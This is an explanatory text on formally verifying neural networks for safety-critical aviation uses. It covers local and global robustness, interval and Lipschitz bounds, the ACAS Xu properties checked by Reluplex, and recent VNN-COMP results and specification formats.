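Let *x* be an input whose correct class is *y*, and let *f* compute a score for each class. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define *f* as locally robust at *x* if

argmax *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and *ε* is the radius. If the output is a number instead of a class, a small change in the input may correctly change the output slightly. Engineers then also need a tolerance *δ*, and the condition becomes |*f*(*x*′) − *y*| ≤ *δ* for every *x*′ within *ε* of *x*.

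Local robustness requires a choice of how to measure the distance between images. Most verification work uses the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The images within a given radius then form a box, because each pixel can vary between its own two limits independently of the others. The usual alternative is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

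The choice of distance measure determines which changes to an image are allowed. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 if distance is the largest change to any pixel, but 2.8 if it is Euclidean. Turning one black pixel white moves it a distance of 1 by either measure. Of these two changes, a box of radius 0.1 therefore allows only the brightening, and a Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows only the white pixel.

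Some definitions compare *f*(*x*′) with the network's own answer at *x* instead of the correct label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's "maximal safe radius", for example, is the largest radius within which the network's answer stays the same. A network that classifies an image of a taxiway as a runway can have a large safe radius at that image and give the same wrong answer everywhere within it.

### Carrying an interval through a network

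Nobody can test every input in a box, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together. The simplest method carries an interval through the network layer by layer. Consider a network with two units in its middle layer:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 2), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* + 3), *f*(*x*) = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1.

For every *x* from −2 to 2, neither sum is negative, so *f*(*x*) = 2(*x* + 2) − (*x* + 3) − 1 = *x*. This network solves the five-point problem perfectly, because the right answer there is *y* = *x*. Suppose the engineers want to prove that it is locally robust at the example *x* = 1, with a radius of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.2. They must show that the output stays between 0.8 and 1.2 for every *x* from 0.9 to 1.1.

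The verifier begins with the interval [0.9, 1.1]. Adding 2 gives [2.9, 3.1] for the first unit, and adding 3 gives [3.9, 4.1] for the second. Neither interval contains negative numbers, so the max operation changes nothing. (It would have turned [−1, 3] into [0, 3].) The lowest possible output combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂:

2 × 2.9 − 4.1 − 1 = 0.7.

The highest combines the highest *h*₁ with the lowest *h*₂:

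2 × 3.1 − 3.9 − 1 = 1.3.

The verifier has proved that the output lies between 0.7 and 1.3, but this bound is too loose to show that the network meets the requirement. The output actually stays between 0.9 and 1.1, well inside the requirement.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent, even though both depend on *x*. An output of 0.7 would need *h*₁ to be at its lowest, where *x* is 0.9, and *h*₂ to be at its highest, where *x* is 1.1, but *x* cannot have both values at once. The same thing happens at every layer of a deep network, and the intervals can become so wide that they no longer rule out any outputs.

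Cutting the box in half solves the problem here. The method bounds the output between 0.8 and 1.1 for inputs from 0.9 to 1.0, and between 0.9 and 1.2 for inputs from 1.0 to 1.1. Both output ranges meet the requirement, so the property holds. But halving the range of every pixel in a 32 × 32 image would produce 2¹⁰²⁴ boxes, about 10³⁰⁸.

A better method tracks formulas instead of numbers. If the verifier records that *h*₁ is *x* + 2 and *h*₂ is *x* + 3, it can combine the terms in *x* and obtain the exact range. Units that may be either on or off within the box are harder to handle. If the sum *z* entering such a unit can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the verifier can bound max(0, *z*) from above by the line 0.75(*z* + 1), which is exact at both ends. At *z* = 0, however, the bound is 0.75, while the unit outputs 0. Each such unit adds some looseness to the verifier's bounds.

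Methods of this kind are sound, so whatever they prove is true, but they are incomplete and sometimes reach no conclusion. A complete verifier treats "on" and "off" as separate cases for each uncertain unit and eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample. With *n* uncertain units there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so in practice it may run out of time.

### How much the boxes cover

A proof for one box constrains nothing outside it. In the five-point problem, boxes of radius 0.1 around −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cover 0.8 units of an interval 4 units long, or 20%, because the two end boxes lie half outside it. With a tolerance of 0.2, the requirement on these boxes still rules out *g*, the function that fits all five points but oscillates between them, because *g* gives about 1.65 at 0.1, where at most 0.2 is allowed. It also rules out the earlier four-unit network with a bump between 0 and 1,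 which gives 1.1 at 0.1.

But a slightly narrower bump passes:

−2 + max(0, *x* + 2) + 12.5 max(0, *x* − 0.1) − 25 max(0, *x* − 0.5) + 12.5 max(0, *x* − 0.9).

This network equals *x* in all five boxes, so it is locally robust at every example. At 0.5 it still gives 5.5.

Larger boxes would cover more, but they need a looser tolerance. With a radius of 0.5, the five boxes cover the whole interval. The right answer changes by 0.5 between the centre of a box and its edge, so the tolerance has to be at least 0.5, or *y* = *x* itself would fail. A function could then give −0.5 at 0.49 and pass. Collecting more examples works better. Twenty boxes of radius 0.1 placed side by side cover the interval, and with a tolerance of 0.2, a function that passes can't be wrong by more than 0.3.

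Twenty examples are easy to collect, but the number needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The possible 28 × 28 images form a cube with 784 dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. A box of radius 0.1 is 0.2 wide, so five fit along each side, and filling the cube takes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Boxes around the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, would cover at most about one part in 10⁵⁴³ of the cube.

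Most of that cube is grey static, so a fairer test is whether the boxes contain real images that the network was not trained on. Geng and colleagues took an MNIST test image of a 1 and found the closest training image, also a 1. The two differ by 0.5294 in at least one pixel, or 135 of the 255 steps from black to white. They also found an adversarial example only 0.2 from that training image, which the network classifies as an 8. Any box around the training image in which the network is robust must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image.

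In every class, even the two closest images with the same label were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in a 2021 competition for neural network verifiers. Geng and colleagues report that boxes around the training images cover 0% of the test images. They propose defining larger regions according to which of the network's units switch on.

If developers proved robustness at a radius of 0.05 for all 60,000 training images, they would have good evidence that the network is not erratic very close to those images. But the proofs would apply to none of the test images, and presumably to hardly any image the network will receive in service. The specification would still be a list of examples, although each entry would now cover the infinitely many inputs in the box around its example.

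### When the box contains the wrong images

These distances are large partly because pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance. If someone moves a handwritten 1 sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edges of the stroke switch between black and white. The distance is close to 1, the largest possible, although every reader sees the same digit. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how a specification should deal with large pixel changes that don't change the meaning. He also asks whether the small changes that researchers study can occur in service, and how a wrong answer would affect the rest of the system.

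The opposite problem is that a small change in the pixels can change the right answer. An aircraft at the far end of a runway in haze might occupy a dozen pixels and be only 0.08 darker than the concrete. A box of radius 0.1 around this image contains an image of the same runway with no aircraft on it. Local robustness would require the network to report an aircraft in that second image too, so a network that correctly reported an empty runway would fail verification.

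If the dataset also includes the image of the empty runway, with its own label and box, the specification contradicts itself. Both images lie in both boxes, and no network can give two answers to one image. In general, boxes of radius *ε* overlap whenever their centres are at most 2*ε* apart. Before training, developers can look for overlapping boxes with different labels. Each overlap is either a labelling mistake or a sign that the radius is too large. This check misses a box that contains images with a different correct label if none of those images is in the dataset. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a radius of 0.12 around a small colour photograph includes "both garbage and good images".

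Even when the scene hardly changes, a box can be wrong for a network that outputs positions. If the aircraft rolls by 1 degree, a runway corner 500 pixels from the centre of the image moves by nearly 9 pixels. A correct network would therefore violate a requirement that the reported corner stay within two pixels of its old position. The required output has to move with the image, which engineers can arrange if they know the geometry.

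They also have to choose the radius. In published work, the safety assessment seldom determines it, though one would expect it to. Geng and colleagues describe the threshold as "user-specified". In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 without deriving any of them from a hazard.

Engineers could derive a radius for camera noise. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels out of 255. A camera that takes 30 images per second, each of 1,024 pixels, makes about 110 million pixel readings an hour. Noise of more than 7.5 standard deviations occurs in about 6 readings in 10¹⁴, or about 7 times in a million hours. That is within the usual limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure, even if every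 such reading caused one. The radius would then be 15 grey levels, or about 0.06 of the full range.

The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful, because nobody can measure enough readings to check it that far from the average. The method is still better than picking a round number, since a reviewer can see what the radius depends on and object to it. But it covers only random camera noise. Fog and low sun change many pixels at once by much more than 0.06, and a box large enough to include those changes would also contain many images with different correct answers.

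### Brightness, contrast and camera movement

A more natural approach is to describe how images change and require robustness only to those changes. Seshia expresses this using a renderer *R*, a program that turns a description of a scene into an image. If two descriptions *s* and *s*′ are similar, then *f*(*R*(*s*)) and *f*(*R*(*s*′)) should be similar too. Engineers can then state the radius in metres, degrees or hours of daylight, the units people already use to describe operating conditions.

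Some changes are simple enough to need no renderer. Elboher and colleagues define a brightness change as adding the same amount *b*, between −*β* and *β*, to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed mean by a factor *c* between 1 − *γ* and 1 + *γ*. In both cases, a single number determines the whole altered image, so the possible images lie along a line instead of filling a box with a thousand dimensions. Because both operations are linear, Elboher and colleagues could add them to the front of the network as an extra layer, with *b* or *c* as its input, and use an ordinary verifier. Blur would fit the same scheme if one mixed the sharp image with a blurred copy in varying proportions.

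Their network was an Airbus prototype that classifies objects on the ground as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing while an aircraft taxis. It has about 8,000 units and takes grey images of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of the 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and Elboher and colleagues examined only those. The analysis of noise and brightness timed out on 48 of them, leaving 1,097. In this table, "noise" means that every pixel can vary separately, as in the boxes above.

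| Change | Largest amount | Images examined | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 (21%) | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 (1%) | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 (98%) | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 (87%) | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,145 | 1,103 (96%) | 42 | 0 |

The network is far more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce sensor noise but cannot predict lighting. However, the brightness result only covers adding a constant to every pixel, which does not reproduce the sharper shadows or the glare on wet concrete when the sun comes out. The changes also interact. When Elboher and colleagues allowed noise of up to 0.05 and a brightness change of up to 0.5 together, the number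 of images they could prove robust fell to 52.

The hypothetical camera above needed a radius of 0.06, so on these figures engineers could prove the property for fewer than a quarter of the images. Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product and is developing more robust ones. Although the network is tiny by the standards of modern vision, each successful proof took about five minutes on average at a noise level of 0.05, and about half an hour at 0.1. The verifier is therefore too slow to run in flight on each new image. Even a faster verifier could show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled an image that the camera has just taken.

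Camera movement is harder to describe than a change in brightness, because it shifts pixels instead of changing their values in place. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for flat scenes. If the runway is flat and nothing stands in front of it, a formula gives the new image for any small change in the camera's position or angle. As the camera turns, each pixel's value follows a curve, for example from black to white to grey as a painted marking passes. The method encloses each curve between straight line segments, proves that the curve never crosses them, and gives these bounds to a verifier.

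They applied it to a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which would help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. They trained the network on LARD, a public collection of runway images, without special effort to make it robust. They could prove that the network's answer stays correct for 16% of the test images when the camera moves by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turns by up to 1 degree.

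These are small movements. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 2.3 metres between two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart, and turbulence can easily turn it by a degree. The network may still answer correctly on the images that were not verified, because the line segments include some images that no camera movement would produce, and the verifier may fail on those. But a certifier would have a guarantee for very few images, and only over a range of movement that an aircraft leaves almost immediately.

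The same method gave better results for handwritten digits, at least for small angles. With a sideways turn of up to 1 degree, Durand and colleagues could verify 76% of the images they tried. The share fell to 25% at 5 degrees and to zero at 10. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, they could verify no images for any of the six kinds of movement tested, although many attempts ran out of time. Training for robustness might improve all these figures, and they recommend it for the runway network.

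Other work on landing has verified a different kind of output, the locations of key points in an image, which software then uses to calculate the aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a new version of the runway collection, cites Kouvaros and colleagues for robustness guarantees on networks that find these points.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, start with a target of known shape, such as standard runway markings, and compute an image that contains every view of it from a range of camera positions. When a real image arrives, they discard the positions that could not have produced it. The remaining positions are certain to include the true one, provided that the noise stays within a stated limit and does not erase the target's edges. Fog that hides part of a marking would violate the second condition. Because geometry determines the right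 answer for every view, the method can guarantee correctness, whereas robustness concerns only stability.

### Global robustness and Lipschitz bounds

Local robustness always depends on a chosen centre. Global robustness requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs, wherever they are:

if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *ε*, then ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *δ*, for all *x* and *x*′ in the domain.

No useful classifier can meet this in its strict form. If a network answers "aircraft" for some images and "no aircraft" for others, almost identical images lie on either side of the boundary between the two answers. Engineers have to allow an exception, such as letting the network answer "uncertain" near the boundary. Global robustness also leaves out the labels, so a network that always answers "no aircraft" satisfies it. Engineers therefore still need examples or some other statement of the right answers.

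For numerical outputs, a *Lipschitz bound* expresses the same idea as a limit on slope. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for all *x* and *x*′.

If such a bound is true, it and the examples together constrain the output across the whole interval, whereas the five boxes covered only a fifth of it. In the five-point problem, the limit of 2 units of output per unit of input that ruled out *g* also rules out both bumps. At 0.75, the output can be at most 1.5, because it must be 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and cannot change faster than the limit, and no output on the interval can be wrong by more than 0.75. If *L* is 1, the only function that fits all five examples is *y* = *x*.

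The statement has to be true of the right answers. A strict limit on slope would prevent a network from reproducing the abrupt 4,000-foot penalty in the ACAS Xu tables. For images, the limit has to allow cases like the aircraft in the haze, where a change of 0.08 in a dozen pixels should reverse the answer. With 784 inputs, most images are so far from any example that even a moderate limit on slope permits almost any output.

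Lipschitz bounds also work for classifiers. Suppose that each class score can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that the top score leads the next by a margin *m*. The top score can fall by *L* per unit while the next one rises by the same amount, so the answer cannot change within a radius of *m*/(2*L*). With scores of 3.0 and 1.0 and *L* = 1, the radius is 1. A computer can do this calculation instantly for any image, including a new one, an advantage over a proof that takes half an hour. As before, the result shows that the answer is stable, but a label is still needed to show that it is correct.

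Finding *L* is the hard part. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) note in *LipSSD* that computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable, so developers usually multiply the constants of the separate layers. The result can be much too high. In the two-unit network above, each middle unit changes by as much as *x* does, so the first layer has a constant of 1 if we measure distance by the largest change. The output layer has weights of 2 and −1, so its constant is 3. The product is 3, but the network's actual slope is 1. The range from 0.7 to 1.3 was too wide for the same reason.

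Developers can avoid large products by building the network so that every layer has a constant of 1. Lébé and colleagues did this for most of an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. The constraint tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, and a training setting controls how much accuracy to give up for robustness. They tested the detector on runway images from LARD, among other collections, by searching for small changes to the images that would make it miss or mislabel objects. They report that it withstood such changes better than the standard version and largely kept its accuracy on unaltered images.

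These are test results, not proofs, because a failed attack does not show that every attack would fail. Lébé and colleagues also did not constrain the part of the network that positions the boxes, because it is still unclear how accurately constrained networks can predict numbers. The bound therefore covers the detector's scores for "runway" but not the location it reports, which a landing system needs.

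Engineers can also define in advance the regions where they know the answer. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) examines software that combines neural networks with knowledge of the physics to identify faults in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. Verifying the whole algorithm was not tractable, so the study verified local robustness for the networks inside it. It then defined sets of inputs for which the classification is certain, and these sets do not have to be centred on an example.

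## Formal properties over regions of the input space

The satellite study began with regions where the engineers already knew the right answer. Engineers can do the same for other networks, without needing a labelled example at the centre of each region. An input-output property is a formal statement that every input in a region gives an output in an acceptable set. Its precondition defines the region *A*, and its postcondition defines the acceptable set *B*:

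*f*(*x*) ∈ *B* for every *x* ∈ *A*.

Local robustness is the special case in which *A* surrounds a labelled example. In the five-point problem, engineers could require an output between 0.3 and 0.7 for every *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. This region contains none of the five examples, but the property still rules out *g*, which outputs 5.5 at *x* = 0.5.

Properties like this are easiest to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The best-known set concerns the networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call it the oldest benchmark in neural network verification.

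### Two properties of the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties on 45 prototype networks, divided up in the same way as the small networks described earlier. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder *ρ*, its direction *θ*, its heading *ψ* relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds *v*_own and *v*_int. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, measured anticlockwise from −π to π. The networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse of the convention in the tables described earlier.

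In words, Property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In symbols, the precondition is

1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980, *v*_int ≥ 960,

and the postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked.

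Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The precondition is

0 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ *θ* ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ *ψ* ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ *v*_own ≤ 1,200, 600 ≤ *v*_int ≤ 1,200.

The intruder is behind the aircraft, to the right, and flying in nearly the same direction. With so much time left, the network should either continue with "weak left" or change to "clear of conflict", but the verifier found an input for which it does neither. The network's output for that input also differed from the lookup table's, so the fault lay in the network, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

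Property 2 failed for a different reason. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of the 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues explain that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The designers wanted this behaviour, so the property was wrong. A verifier only compares a network with a property, so it can't tell whether a violation comes from a fault in the network or in the property.

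### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex, the verifier in the 2017 work, searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If no such input exists, the property holds. The search builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. Everything in these networks is linear except the rule that turns negative values into zero. Reluplex therefore gives each unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate that rule.

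A network with two units shows how this works:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *f*(*x*) = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The network computes *y* = *x*. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 1 for every *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. The solver looks for a violation, an *x* in that range with an output of at least 1. If it ignores the max rule, it can choose *x* = 0.4, *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0, which satisfies all the linear conditions. But the max rule requires *h*₁ to be 0.4 when *x* is 0.4. Lowering *h*₁ to 0.4 brings the output below 1, and raising *x* to 1 puts *x* outside the range.

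The solver can also tighten the bounds. Since *x* is at least 0.4, the sum entering the first unit is positive, so *h*₁ = *x*. The sum entering the second is negative, so *h*₂ = 0. The output is therefore at most 0.6, and no violation exists.

If the region had run from −0.6 to 0.6, either unit could have been on or off, and the solver might have had to consider the cases separately. With 300 units there can be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm may take exponentially long on some networks. In practice, they often found that once the solver had split about a tenth of the units into cases, the bounds determined whether the rest were on or off.

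These are their results, with the total time for all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer:

| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" not the worst | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23.0 |
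| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, slower, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
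| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 edition includes the ten ACAS Xu properties as 186 separate problems and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas Reluplex needed 50 hours for Property 6. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams entered and that the main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 sets the year before.

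α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that only searched for counterexamples and computed bounds, without splitting problems into cases, still solved 1,551.

These percentages do not show how a verifier would perform on an aircraft maker's own properties, because the people who proposed the problems also selected them. The proposers of one set removed images that a simple method could already verify and those that an ordinary attack could break. Network size can also be misleading, since the largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change.

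For certification, a verifier's wrong answers matter as much as its speed. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A reviewer can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is much harder, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring verifiers to produce proofs is a longer-term goal.

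Many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the edge of a property may count as valid or invalid depending on how the computer runs the network. An aircraft maker would need to leave a margin for rounding or verify the arithmetic of the aircraft's own processor.

### How much ten properties constrain

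Faster verifiers let engineers check more properties, but someone still has to write them. The ACAS Xu set shows how little ten properties can cover. The precondition of Property 7 spans the full range of all five inputs, so it can serve as the input space for measuring the others. This is the calculation for Property 3:

| Input | Full range | Range in Property 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0.49% |
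| Direction | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 | 1.9% |
| Heading | −π to π | 3.10 to π | 0.66% |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 20% |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so Property 3 constrains one part in 40 million of the input space. Within that region, it rules out only one of the five advisories.

Volume is a crude measure, since an intruder directly ahead matters more than one far behind. But Property 3 also leaves out important inputs. The two aircraft are closing at at least 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn the system can advise would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. The property does not constrain what the network advises ten or twenty seconds earlier, when a turn could still prevent a collision.

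Properties 1 and 2 share a region that makes up 0.02% of the input space, and Property 8 covers 0.11%. Property 4's region has no volume because it fixes the intruder's heading at exactly zero. Property 7 covers the whole space, but it applies to one network, rules out two of the five advisories, and was the only property for which Reluplex reached no answer.

A deliberately bad network could replace 41 of the 45 networks and still satisfy every property that applies to them. Suppose its scores are always 0 for "strong left", 1 for "clear of conflict" and 2 for the other three advisories. It would tell the aircraft to turn hard left in every situation, including when the intruder is on the left. It would satisfy Properties 1 to 4 because "clear of conflict" always scores less than 1,500 and is never the best or the worst. It would also satisfy Property 9, which requires "strong left". It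 would violate Properties 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, but these apply only to the other four networks.

### Properties that compare inputs

Engineers can cover far more of the input space by specifying how outputs at different inputs relate to each other. For example, requiring monotonicity in the five-point problem excluded *g* and limited the output in every gap between the examples.

Monotonicity becomes less useful as the number of input components grows. Seshia and colleagues define it for inputs that have a partial order, so some pairs may not be comparable. In their loan example, monotonicity does not let the bank compare an applicant who earns more with one who owes less. If two inputs with *n* independent components are drawn at random, the probability that one is at least as large as the other in every component is 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 1 for a single component, 1/16 for five, and about 10⁻²³⁶ for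 the 784 pixels of a small image. With hundreds of components, an example therefore gives almost no information about a randomly chosen input.

A plausible monotonicity property can also be false. One example for ACAS Xu is the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never score worse when the intruder is farther away. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and will lose vertical separation in 20 seconds. An intruder 5,000 feet away passes safely above or below after 5 seconds, but one 20,000 feet away arrives just as the vertical separation disappears. The farther intruder is more dangerous, so a network that satisfied the property would be wrong.

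*Semantic invariance* is another kind of property in the survey by Seshia and colleagues. Engineers divide the inputs into classes and require the same output throughout each class. A car detector, for example, should give the same answer wherever the car appears in the image. Collision avoidance has a related symmetry in which reflecting an encounter from left to right should also reflect the advisory. The previous advisory changes sides too, so this property links the network for "weak left" to the one for "weak right". When the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and the intruder is exactly head-on, the encounter is its own reflection, so the scores for left and right turns must be equal and some other rule has to choose between them.

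A verifier can check a property of two inputs by placing two copies of the network side by side and searching for a pair of inputs that violates the property. This doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues tried it for global robustness and succeeded only on small networks. The same method can compare two different networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe *equivalence* properties, which require two networks to give similar outputs for the same input. An aircraft maker could use such a property to show that rounding the weights for the aircraft's computer has not changed any advisory within a region.

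Some properties in the survey do not involve a particular pair of inputs. For example, one definition of fairness requires the probability of each decision to be independent of a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's sex. Checking this requires a distribution of inputs, as checking a performance target does.

A network that always gives the same output satisfies monotonicity and invariance, just as it satisfies global robustness, so engineers also need examples or regional properties.

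### An estimator for worn bearings

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The study addressed EASA's learning assurance objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model.

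Collins also contributed a set of problems about remaining useful life to VNN-COMP, which shows how such requirements become properties. It has three networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Their 400 to 800 inputs are sensor readings taken at successive moments. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property:

| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| The estimate is robust to disturbed readings | Between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a test example |
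| The estimate responds to a trend in the right direction | Inputs shift steadily by 5% to 20% from a test example |
| The estimate is plausible for a given condition | If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimated life lies in an expected range |

Only the plausibility requirement has a region that engineers can choose without starting from an example. In the smallest input, the robustness property fixes at least 384 of the 400 readings at their values in one test example, so it covers a thin slice of the input space, as the boxes around images do.

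Bearings are a favourable case because engineers know how they wear. They may be able to specify, for example, that stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's estimated life. Even this property would have to exclude any period that includes maintenance such as a lubricant change. Nobody has comparable physical knowledge of how the brightness of a single pixel should affect a runway detector.

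EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the demonstrations produced evidence about data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concludes that formal methods can assess whether a model complies with its intended behaviour, which supports several objectives in the concept paper, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. This is encouraging for networks that read physical sensors, but a camera network would need proofs over many more inputs, and its engineers would have fewer true statements to prove.

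### Writing a property down

A verifier needs the property in a machine-readable format. Most verifiers use VNN-LIB, the standard format in VNN-COMP. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the property. For Property 3, it sets limits on the five inputs and requires "clear of conflict" to score no higher than any of the other four advisories. If no input meets these conditions, the property holds.

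Cordeiro and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the original format. It had no formal definition, so two tools could read the same file differently. It could refer to only one network at a time and had no compact way to describe a large input. In their example, a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for an image with 792 inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. That year's competition included 50 problems, called "monotonic ACAS Xu", that exist only in the new version.

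Both versions are also hard to check because engineers write requirements about aircraft in feet and degrees, but networks usually receive normalised numbers. If the developers subtract the midpoint of each input's range and divide by the range's width, a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.4753 to −0.4704, and a speed of 980 feet per second becomes 0.3. A reviewer who reads "−0.4753" in the file can't easily tell whether it is right.

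The file may also become wrong if the developers retrain the network for distances of up to 122,000 feet and forget to update it. The same numbers would then describe an intruder between about 3,000 and 3,600 feet away. The verifier may still find a correct proof, but of a property that nobody intended to check.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two descriptions the *embedding gap*. A function *e* converts the physical quantities in situation *s* into inputs for the network *f*, and *u* converts the network's outputs into an advisory. The aircraft therefore acts on *u*(*f*(*e*(*s*))). The verifier checks only *f*, so an error in *e* or *u* can make a proof about *f* irrelevant.

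Two newer languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let engineers write specifications at a higher level and translate them for the verifier. Before verification starts, Vehicle checks that the sizes of inputs and outputs match. It can also pass a proved property to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, where engineers can combine it with statements about the rest of the system. CAISAR works with more verifiers and can handle several networks in one specification, but its type system is less expressive and can't check sizes in the same way. With either language, a reviewer can read a definition instead of thousands of lines of limits, but still has to decide whether it describes the right aircraft and the right danger.

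### Whether more properties approach completeness

Each true property rules out some wrong behaviour, so for a network with five physical inputs, a team could in principle keep adding properties until nothing important remained unspecified. Filling the input space without overlap would take about 920 properties the size of Property 8, or 40 million the size of Property 3.

Properties that gave exact answers over small enough regions would amount to a copy of the ACAS Xu table. The 2021 safety net came close to this, with 304,000 boxes for one small part of the problem. Engineers can generate such properties automatically if they already have a table, but otherwise every property has to come from somebody's knowledge of the task, which may fall far short of covering the input space.

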